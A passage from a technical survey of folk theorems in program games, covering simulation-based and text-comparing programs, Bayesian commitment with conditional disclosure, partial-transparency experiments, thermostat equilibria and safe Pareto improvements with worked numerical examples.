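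4p(1 − d) − d ≤ 0, or equivalently d ≥ 4p/(4p + 1).

Since p is at least 3/4, so is d. Pirate 2's program therefore has depth t + 1 or more with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2 could defect at those depths, and by the same calculation pirate 1's program would need depth t + 2 or more with probability at least 3/4. But t was the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, so there is no such equilibrium.

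Pirates 1 and 2 would each have to look one level deeper than the other, with a probability that never falls below 3/4. Programs that halt cannot do this, because their probability of reaching a given depth must approach zero as the depth grows.

The same reasoning excludes mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 9, 4, 1 and 0. To deter a player who defects with probability p, the other must notice with probability at least 5p/(4 + 4p), which is at least 1/4 whenever p is at least 1/4. Each player again has to look deeper than the other without end, so repeated sampling can't sustain mutual cooperation. In the trust game, only player 2 is tempted to deviate, so player 1 can look one level deeper without player 2 having to look deeper still.

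The distribution of depths can matter too. In another example by Cooper and colleagues, a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and 99 citizens each pay or evade taxes. A dictatorship suffers only if all 99 evade, so to deter a government that is usually a dictatorship, the citizens must nearly always notice. But a citizen gains 1 by evading in a democracy and loses only 0.1 by paying under a dictatorship, so to deter rare evasion, the government must become a dictatorship about ten times as often as any one citizen evades.

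The government's program therefore has to reach very large depths more often than the citizens' programs do, but most of the time the citizens' programs have to go deeper than the government's. If each program stops with a fixed probability at every level, no choice of probabilities meets both requirements. Theorem 8 does not rule out an equilibrium in which the government's program acts immediately 80% of the time and each citizen's program has depth 1 99% of the time.

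### Comparing texts instead

Tennenholtz's programs can sustain cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. To defect three quarters of the time, Pirate 1 would have to submit a different program text, and both of the other programs would respond to the changed text by hiring lawyers. Pirate 1 would then get 9 instead of 10, however rarely the new program defects.

Simulation-based programs still have the advantage of tolerating differences in code. If an uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot always takes the same action in equilibrium, its player can replace it with any program that takes that action against the others, without changing anyone's payoff.

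### Outcomes still in doubt

Nobody has determined exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can reach with private randomness. Cooper and colleagues show that for two players, Theorem 8 does not rule out any strictly individually rational outcome that meets two further conditions. The first is that any other pair of strategies leaves at least one player worse off. The second is that this remains true when the players depart from the outcome only rarely and independently. They don't know whether simulationist programs can sustain all of these outcomes.

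Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might reach more of them. It takes several samples of each player's action in the early rounds and only one in later rounds, which limits the total depth. To avoid punishing a player for punishing someone else, it also checks whether each simulated action is what the intended program would have done in the same situation. They conjecture which equilibria the program can sustain but have not proved it.

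In February 2026, Oesterheld still listed the general case as open. Duclaux and colleagues have since enumerated equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma for fixed libraries of programs. This is a different problem because a deviator can choose only programs from the library.

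## Hidden information and partly visible programs, 2013 to 2026

The folk theorems discussed so far assume that players know each other's payoffs and that a program can read or run everything the others submit. If players know less, they may not know which punishment would hurt a deviator most, or may not notice that anyone has deviated. Deterring a player from deviating may then require giving them more than their ordinary minimax payoff.

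### Punishing a player whose payoffs are unknown

A player's type is what they privately know about the game, such as how much they value a prize or how strong their army is. In a Bayesian game, chance draws the types with probabilities that everyone knows, and each player learns only their own type before choosing an action. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to the others, whatever their own type, averaging over the types the others might have.

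A set of payoffs is interim individually rational if each type gets at least what the others can hold it to without knowing which type it is. "Interim" refers to the stage at which players know their own types but not the others'. In symbols, there must be a punishment τ₋ᵢ for each player i such that

xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ max over aᵢ of E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)] for every type tᵢ,

where xᵢ(tᵢ) is the payoff of type tᵢ and the average E is over the other players' types. The punishers may use what they know about themselves, but the same punishment has to work against every type of player i.

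An example by Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, shows how much this matters. Player 1 is either type h or type l, and player 2 doesn't know which. Each cell gives player 1's payoff as type h, then as type l:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If player 2 knew player 1's type, player 2 could hold type h to 0 by playing right and type l to 0 by playing left. Without knowing it, player 2 can only choose a probability λ of playing left. Type h then gets λ by playing top, and type l gets 1 − λ by playing bottom. Player 1's payoffs are therefore interim individually rational only if the two types' payoffs sum to at least 1. Payoffs of 1/4 for each type do not meet this condition, although both are above the minimax payoff of 0 for a known type.

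The example also shows that a type may have no threshold of its own, because player 2 can hold type h to 0.2 only by leaving type l with 0.8.

In an infinitely repeated version without discounting, by contrast, each type can get a payoff of 1/4 in equilibrium. Player 2 can watch what player 1 does and adapt, for example by playing right if player 1 always plays top. Player 1 has to play top and bottom equally often to reveal nothing that player 2 can exploit. If player 2 also plays left half the time, either type gets 1/4.

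The complication disappears if one punishment is the harshest possible against every type. Forges and Salomon call this a uniform punishment and note that it exists in many economic models, including auctions and competition between a few large firms. Each type then has a single threshold, the same as if the punishers knew the player's type.

### Forges's theorem and the incentive to lie

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the commitment theorem of Kalai and colleagues to Bayesian games. Players learn their types and then choose commitments that can depend on the others' commitments. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible.

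Incentive compatibility means that no type would do better if the players treated it as another type. The condition is necessary because a commitment device can react to the other devices but not to the types of the players who chose them. If a weak player submits the device a strong player would have chosen, nobody can tell the difference, so no threat of punishment can deter the lie.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts a model of war from Slantchev and Tarar. The following numbers illustrate the condition in that model. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets the territory, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is strong with probability 1/4 and would then win with probability 0.7. Otherwise it is weak and would win with probability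 0.3. Only country 2 knows whether it is strong or weak.

A war gives country 2 an average payoff of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 can hold both types to these payoffs by offering nothing, which is a uniform punishment. Country 2 can hold country 1 to an average of 0.5 by rejecting every offer.

Without commitments, country 1 does best to risk war by offering 0.2. A weak country 2 accepts this offer and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of 0.65. An offer of 0.6 would always avoid war but leave country 1 with only 0.4. The lower offer is better for country 1 as long as the probability that country 2 is strong is below 2/3.

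War wastes 0.2, so both countries could gain by avoiding it. For example, they could divide the territory so that country 2 gets 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Each country would then get 0.1 more than its threshold. But a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get 0.7, so this division is not incentive compatible.

No other peaceful agreement meets all of Forges's conditions here. If there is never a war, both types of country 2 must get the same share on average, or one would imitate the other. That share must be at least 0.6 to satisfy a strong country 2, which leaves country 1 with at most 0.4, below its threshold of 0.5. A strong country 2 has to fight at least 40% of the time so that a weak one would rather accept 0.44 than pretend to be strong.

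| Outcome | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Country 1 gambles | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Same share for both types | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Strong country 2 fights 40% of the time | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Division by strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Binding commitments still achieve more than repetition in some of these games. Forges and Salomon discuss a Battle of the Sexes in which each person may be normal or greedy. A normal person gets 3 for seeing their favourite film together, 1 for seeing the other film together and 0 for going alone. A greedy person only wants to see their own favourite. In one possible arrangement, two normal people toss a coin to choose the film, a normal person goes along with a greedy one, and two greedy people each see their own favourite.

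Let p be the probability that the other person is normal. An honest normal person averages 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. A normal person who pretends to be greedy gets 3 if the other is normal and 0 if the other is greedy. With binding commitments, honesty is at least as good as lying if 1 + p ≥ 3p, or p ≤ 1/2. In the repeated game, a liar who learns that the other person is greedy can abandon the plan and get the minimax payoff of 3/4. Honesty is then at least as good only if 1 + p ≥ 3p + ¾(1 − p), or p ≤ 1/5.

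*Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that for some public good games, the repeated game may not even have an equilibrium, while the set of payoffs in Forges's theorem is never empty.

### Disclosing a type on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the incentive constraint by letting players prove their types. Each player's commitment device reads the other devices, then chooses an action and which other players may learn its owner's type. A device can keep the type secret but cannot disclose a false one. In this model, the equilibrium payoffs are all the feasible and interim individually rational payoffs, whether or not they are incentive compatible.

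The division by strength is now an equilibrium outcome. A weak country 2 can no longer get 0.7 by submitting a strong country's device, because the device would have to disclose that the country is weak. If the weak country discloses nothing, country 1 offers nothing and the weak country gets 0.2 instead of 0.3.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem covers only efficient payoffs that are also interim individually rational, although they describe efficient payoffs as always attainable. A payoff is efficient if nobody can improve on it without hurting someone else. Giving country 1 the entire territory, for example, would be efficient but not individually rational, because country 2 would rather fight.

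The equilibrium devices work much like Tennenholtz's programs:

1. Each device checks whether every other device is the intended one.
2. If they all are, everyone discloses their type to everyone else and plays the intended actions for those types.
3. If only player j's device is different, the others still disclose their types to one another, but not to player j.
4. They then play the punishment for player j, which may depend on their own types.

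Interim individual rationality guarantees a punishment that works against every type of player j, so the punishers don't need to know j's type. They must keep their own types secret from j, however, because j might otherwise find a better response.

A further detail of the war model shows why. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to measure its strength would also discover the weak point's location. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place gains country 1 an extra 0.05 and costs country 2 0.1, while an attack on the wrong place costs country 1 0.1. Country 1 would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. If country 1 deviates, country 2 can hold it to 0.5 by rejecting every offer, but only if the location stays secret, because country 1 could get 0.55 if it knew where to attack.

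The weak point is also why disclosure has to be conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), points out that without the weak point, a strong country 2 would let the inspectors in. Country 1 would then take a refusal as a sign of weakness, so it would learn country 2's type either way. With the weak point, a strong country 2 that let the inspectors in would be offered 0.6 and then lose 0.1 in an attack. It would do better to stay silent and fight for 0.6. A conditional device discloses country 2's type only if country 1's device is committed to the fair division and to not attacking.

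The proof has a gap when punishments are randomised. It assumes that the deviator's action is independent of the punishers' random draws, but in the model every device reads the same random signal. In Matching Pennies, a deviator's device could use the signal to predict which side the punisher will show, and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The theorem therefore requires the punishers to have some random draws that the deviator's device can't read, as in the earlier models with correlated punishments.

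### A simulation-based version

Devices that check for exact copies are as fragile as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a simulation-based program. It extends Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot to private information and more than two players. When choosing an action, it normally simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose their types and play the intended actions. If they do, it plays its intended action, and otherwise it punishes. It decides whether to disclose its own type in a similar way, but also discloses to players who are helping to punish someone else.

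Getting the programs to halt is harder than with known payoffs. A program cannot play its intended action without simulating the others, because that action may depend on types that have not been disclosed. The programs therefore read a shared random number for each level of simulation. If the numbers at two successive levels are both below ε, the programs at one level disclose their types unconditionally, and the programs at the level above use this information to play the intended actions. Each program can read the numbers for its own level and the next but has no access to its depth, so it cannot determine whether it is being simulated.

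These unconditional steps give a deviator something to exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no type can gain more than

δ = u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. This is about 23% of u if ε is 0.1 and 2% if ε is 0.01. A smaller ε makes the simulations longer. The second of two successive numbers below ε comes at level 110 on average when ε is 0.1, and at level 10,100 when it is 0.01.

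The result doesn't require a margin because it is about an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may gain slightly by deviating. The folk theorem of Cooper and colleagues uses the margin to rule out any gain.

Readable programs and secret types are also hard to combine in practice, since anyone who reads the code may find the type in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the private information. They also suggest that AI agents put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices permit. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the environment deletes its contents.

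### Seeing only part of a program

Even without secret types, players may have only partial access to each other's programs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied an early model of this kind in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program sees a single number measuring how similar it is to its opponent, and uses that number to choose an action, possibly at random.

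CliqueBot is an extreme case because it checks only whether the two programs are identical. A less strict program could cooperate whenever the measured difference is below some cutoff. Two such programs are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma if every program that would defect against them differs by more than the cutoff. If a player can write a program that defects but stays below the cutoff, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

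Duclaux and colleagues proposed a more general model in November 2026. Two players choose programs from a finite set that both know. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each possible opponent produces. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the actual program, the model is an ordinary program game. If every program produces the same belief, the belief gives no information about the opponent's choice, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

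In between, a belief may only narrow down the possibilities, and it may be misleading. A program that cooperates only when it believes its opponent will cooperate can therefore be exploited, unlike FairBot, which requires proof.

### Deviations that nobody can see

A player has undetectable deviations if they can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent learns. More precisely, for any program p the player might submit, any belief b it might receive and any action a, there must be another program that gives the opponent's program the same belief as p does and takes action a when it receives b.

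Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure equilibria in the program game are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and take actions a₁ and a₂. Let x be player 1's best response to a₂ in the base game.
2. Player 1 can submit a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays x in this situation.
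3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂. Player 1 now gets u₁(x, a₂).
4. Since the original programs were in equilibrium, this can't be more than u₁(a₁, a₂). So a₁ was already a best response to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
6. Conversely, constant programs make every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game an equilibrium outcome, as in an ordinary program game.

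The minimax payoff is therefore the relevant threshold only if the punishment can depend on the deviation. When the opponent's program can't react, a deviator doesn't face the minimax strategy. The deviator faces the action that the opponent was going to play anyway, and can choose the best response to it. To be content with the outcome (a₁, a₂), player 1 needs at least

max over x of u₁(x, a₂),

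which is never less than the minimax payoff in pure strategies and is often more. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 would need 5 to have no reason to deviate from mutual cooperation, instead of the minimax payoff of 1. Mutual cooperation pays 3, so a margin of 2 above the minimax payoff is no help.

The incentive constraint in Forges's theorem has the same cause. The other players can't tell when a player submits another type's device. Verifiable disclosure reveals this deviation, so the threat of punishment can deter it.

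The first four steps of the proof use only player 1's ability to deviate undetectably. If just one player has this ability, that player must still be playing a best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out cooperation in any pure equilibrium. The player who can deviate undetectably will defect, and the other player must then defect too, since submitting DefectBot guarantees at least 1.

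In the trust game in which player 2 either keeps all $6 or returns $4, the outcome depends on which player can hide a deviation. If player 2's program is fully visible, player 1 can send the money only when that program always returns $4. Player 1 then gets $4, the most player 1 can get in this game, and so has no reason to use a hidden deviation. If player 2 can hide a deviation, player 2 will keep any money sent, so player 1 won't send it.

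Testing a program has a similar limit. If player 2 can only observe how player 1's program behaves on certain test inputs, player 1 can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs without player 2 noticing. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter a deviation only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. Simulation-based programs rely on the same condition.

Undetectable deviations also require enough programs that look alike. For each belief the opponent can receive about the player's program, the player needs at least one program per action. With eight programs and two actions, for instance, this allows at most four different beliefs. With five or more, at least one belief corresponds to only one program, and replacing that program changes what the opponent sees.

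### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues ran computer experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Both players choose from eight programs:

- **CooperateBot** and **DefectBot** always take the same action.
- **TitForTatBot** simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
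- **DBot** simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- **OBot** cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- **EBot** defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors them.
- **DupocBot** is a FairBot with a limit on proof length.
- **CupodBot** cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

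With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one group both players always cooperate and get 2, and in another both always defect and get 0. The third group has only one equilibrium, in which each player randomises between CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both players then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program is needed in all of these equilibria.

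The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

Under partial transparency, each program computes what it would do against every opponent that its belief allows. It cooperates if the opponents with which it would cooperate have a total probability of at least α, which measures the program's caution. Suppose DupocBot has no information about its opponent, so each of the eight programs has probability 1/8. It would cooperate with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and itself, which have a total probability of 3/8, so it defects if α is 0.5 or more.

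The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance by behaviour, counting the opponents against which two programs act differently, and by syntax, counting the changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes, and tested every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

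For each level of caution from 0.5 up, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium outcome at a certain level of transparency and remains one at all higher levels:

| Caution α | Transparency needed, behavioural measure | Transparency needed, syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

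With the behavioural measure and α = 0.8, every equilibrium consists of mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium also exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Below this threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycle between programs and cooperate about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

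More cautious programs need more transparency because they cooperate only on stronger evidence. At α = 1, cooperation requires complete certainty. In the experiment, this means transparency must be 1, because at any lower level the beliefs give every program some probability.

The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain these thresholds by itself. With the behavioural measure, every change of program is detectable in principle once transparency is above 0, because the eight programs all behave differently and so produce different beliefs. But a slight change in belief rarely moves the total probability across α, so the opponent's program usually takes the same action. Punishment can deter a deviation only if the deviation changes that action.

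The experiments cover only one set of programs and one rule for acting on beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always makes more outcomes sustainable. A more informative belief can expose a deviation, but it also changes what the intended programs do.

The single thresholds also depend on an open question in logic. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search for a proof about DefectBot fails. Nobody knows whether that proof fits within the same length limit. The figures above assume that it doesn't. If it does, full cooperation is still an equilibrium outcome at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency.

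## Which outcome above the threshold is played

In most games, many outcomes give every player more than their minimax payoff, and the folk theorems don't determine which one is played. Some of these outcomes are very bad for everyone. Others are good for everyone but favor some players, and players who aim for different ones can end up punishing each other.

### A hundred thermostats

Jessica Taylor describes an extreme case in her 2023 post *hell is game theory folk theorems*. A hundred prisoners each set a dial to a number from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings, and each prisoner's payoff is minus the temperature.

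The players have no conflict of interest. Turning one dial down by a degree cools the place by 0.01 degrees for everybody. Each player therefore does best to choose 30 whatever the others do. In the only Nash equilibrium of the base game, everyone chooses 30 and the temperature is 30 degrees.

In Taylor's version the players repeat this game, but the example also works as a one-shot program game. Suppose all hundred players submit a version of Tennenholtz's program that chooses 99 if all the texts match and 100 if any differs. The temperature is then 99. A player who submits a different program faces 99 dials set to 100 and can do no better than choose 30, which gives

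(99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3 degrees.

The minimax payoff is −99.3. At 99 degrees each player gets 0.3 more than this, so the outcome is strictly individually rational, and nobody gains by deviating alone. The same construction sustains any common setting from 30 to 99.3.

In the repeated version, everyone chooses 99 until somebody sets a dial lower, and then everyone chooses 100 in the next round. A player who switches to 30 for one round lowers the temperature to 98.31, a gain of 0.69, but the punishment round is then a degree hotter than it would have been. A player who refuses to join a punishment gains 0.7, but makes the following round a degree hotter. Nobody gains from either deviation if the discount factor is at least 0.7. In the program game, as before, patience doesn't matter. Simulation-based programs with shared randomness can also sustain 99 degrees, provided ε is at most 0.3.

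Many readers objected that nobody would punish a person for cooling the place down. One of them noted that the equilibrium is weak, because a player who chooses 99 but would never punish anyone does just as well as the rest. If enough players were unwilling to punish, the threat would disappear. Comparing texts prevents this, since the other 99 programs would punish a program that lacked the threat.

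The objection is still reasonable as a prediction of what players would do. Players who could talk beforehand would agree to put 30 in the program instead of 99, since they all prefer it. The theorem shows only that if everyone had already submitted the program with 99, no player could do better by changing only their own program.

### Deviating together

Two players could escape together. If both choose 30 and the other 98 choose 100, the temperature is 98.6, which is lower than 99. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a reply to Taylor, argues that the 99-degree equilibrium is not robust. Equilibria at lower temperatures withstand larger groups. When k players choose 30 and the rest punish them, the temperature is 100 − 0.7k, so the smallest group that gains by deviating is:

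| Temperature in equilibrium | Players who must deviate together |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2 |
| 98 | 3 |
| 90 | 15 |
| 65 | 51 |
| 31 | 99 |
| 30 | No group gains |

The minimax condition deters deviations only by single players. A strong Nash equilibrium is also stable against deviations by groups, meaning that no set of players can all benefit by changing their strategies together.

For programs that compare texts, this leads to a stricter individual rationality condition. For every group of players, the other players must have a punishment that leaves at least one member of the group no better off, whatever the group does. When the group is a single player, this is the ordinary condition. When the group includes all players, nobody is left to punish them, so no other outcome may be better for everyone. This last requirement alone rules out every thermostat equilibrium above 30 degrees.

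Some outcomes meet the stricter condition. One is full contribution in the earlier game, where three players each keep a coin or put it in a pot that is doubled and shared equally. Full contribution gives everyone 2. When two players deviate and the third keeps its coin, the two get 4/3 each if both contribute and 1 each if both keep theirs. If only one of them contributes, that player gets 2/3 and the other gets 5/3. All of these payoffs are below 2, so no pair can gain by deviating.

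Other games have no such outcome. Suppose three people vote on how to divide $300, any division with two votes takes effect, and nobody gets anything if all three votes differ. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, because the other two can vote to share the money between themselves. An equal division gives each player $100 more than that, but any two can deviate and take $150 each. Two players can also gain by deviating from any other division, because the two with the smallest shares have at most $200 between them and could take all $300.

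Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied this problem in a 2009 paper, *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*. A mediator is a reliable party that follows a rule announced in advance and acts for any players who authorise it, while the others act for themselves. In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group can benefit all its members by withdrawing from the mediator or by giving it different messages. In the coin game, a mediator could sustain full contribution by not contributing the remaining players' coins if anyone withdrew. It can't help in the voting game, because two players who withdraw still have two votes.

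### Programs that enforce different outcomes

Players who want to avoid bad equilibria may still disagree about the good ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The principals meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
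|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 2 minimizes player 1's best expected payoff by choosing slot 1 with probability 1/7 and each of the other slots with probability 3/7. Player 1 then expects 3/7 from any slot, so 3/7 is player 1's minimax payoff and, by symmetry, player 2's. Meeting in any slot gives both players more than 3/7.

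Suppose player 1 submits Tennenholtz's program with slot 1 as the intended outcome, and player 2 submits it with slot 2. Each program punishes the other player because the other program's text differs from its own. The players meet only 31% of the time, and each averages 3/7, even though both intended outcomes are strictly individually rational and each program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

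As in Fudenberg and Maskin's game with costly punishment, a mismatch can also leave everyone below the minimax payoff. If half the thermostat players submit a program that enforces 30 degrees and the other half submit one that enforces 31, everyone suffers 100 degrees.

Nash equilibrium rules out such failures because each player's program must be a best response to what the others actually submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead use subjective equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given their own beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, player 1 may expect player 2 to submit a program that insists on slot 2 but gives in to an opponent that always chooses slot 1. Player 1 then does best by submitting a program that always chooses slot 1. If player 2 reasons the same way about slot 2, the programs choose different slots and each player gets 0.

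### Safe Pareto improvements

A compromise is hard to reach if the players disagree about what would happen without it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will see an advantage in tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

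A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It changes how the players play so that everyone does at least as well as they would have done otherwise, however the original game would have turned out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army:

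| | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is always better than not raising one, so both countries raise one. They fight a war if both demand the desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts, and has no idea how likely war is.

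The parliaments can tell their commissions not to raise an army, and reward them as if two demands still led to war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as in the top left of the table: −3 each if both demand, 2 for the one that demands and 0 for the other if only one does, and 1 each if neither does. If they play this game the way they would have played the original, the only change for the countries is that a harmless dispute worth 1 each replaces a war worth −3 each.

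The parliaments can see that this is an improvement without knowing the odds of war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country averages 0.75 under the original instructions and 1 under the new ones.

Each country might still be tempted to raise an army while the other doesn't, so the instructions have to be conditional. Each parliament submits a program that follows the new instructions if the other program is analogous, and otherwise sends the army to demand the desert. A country that deviates then gets at most 0, its minimax payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can sustain any safe Pareto improvement in this way if the original way of playing gives each of them at least their minimax payoff. The improvement then also gives each player at least that much, since it leaves no one worse off.

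The method assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions does not affect their other choices. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. This last assumption can fail when names matter, as when people coordinate on whichever option stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such cases by assuming that the context is irrelevant.

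The desert game is also convenient because the actions without an army form a harmless copy of those with one, which Chicken lacks. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the drivers get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players commit to act in the real game according to tokens, which are otherwise meaningless, and then choose the tokens. They will treat the token game like the original only if each player's payoffs in it equal the old ones multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

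This is too restrictive in Chicken. When only one driver dares, the payoffs are 5 and 1, and neither driver can get more without the other getting less. These outcomes must therefore keep their payoffs, which fixes both 5 and 1 for each driver. If a straight line maps old payoffs to new ones and leaves two of them unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, including the −9 for a crash.

An outsider can help the drivers get around this. The drivers commit never to crash, and if both choose the "dare" token, they pay the outsider the 24 points they save, so each still gets −9. The outsider buys this contract in advance, and the drivers split the price. If each driver chooses "dare" with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. At that price, the drivers' combined average rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total in the game. Unlike the drivers, the outsider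 has to estimate how likely both are to choose "dare".

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9 actions to see how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Letting players commit to paying each other, or to destroying some of their own payoff, made improvements substantially more common and larger than under earlier methods. Payments helped the token games most, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

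Choosing among the outcomes above the threshold is called the selection problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate it by adding an option that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully when both sides demand it. Aliceland prefers the improvement that uses this option, and Bobbesia prefers the original one. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side demands and still do no worse than with no improvement. But the players then need another rule for when both do this.

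*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone who decides which game other people will play, such as the designer of a mechanism with several equilibria.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements into the programs themselves. Each player takes the program they would have submitted anyway, the default, and wraps it in a renegotiation program:

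1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, run the default against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up a proposed improvement on that outcome. If the other program proposes the same one, carry it out, and otherwise keep the default outcome.

In the meeting game, the defaults might be "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", which give both players 0. If both programs propose slot 3 in that case, each player gets 1.

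Renegotiating can't hurt a player if other programs treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would treat its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this. They find it implausible that a program would punish a player just for being willing to renegotiate.

However, the players may propose different improvements, such as slot 1 and slot 2, in which case they still disagree. In a second version, each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from those in both sets. The set can depend on the other player's program. If it were fixed, a player who added slot 3 to reach a deal with a stubborn opponent might also get slot 3 against an opponent who would have conceded more.

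The main theorem is that every player will be willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. If the players in the meeting game can randomise jointly, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between the two, and each player gets at least 1 in all of them.

If the two programs' sets of outcomes would otherwise not overlap, player 1 can add to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 can do the reverse. The sets then share the outcome in which both get 1. Player 1 risks little, because none of the added outcomes gives player 2 more than its worst efficient outcome, so player 2 has no new reason to hold out. The theorem assumes that the players are certain of this, that the range of outcomes is continuous, and that the selection rule doesn't make anyone worse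 off when the players add better options.

This floor can be higher or lower than the minimax payoff:

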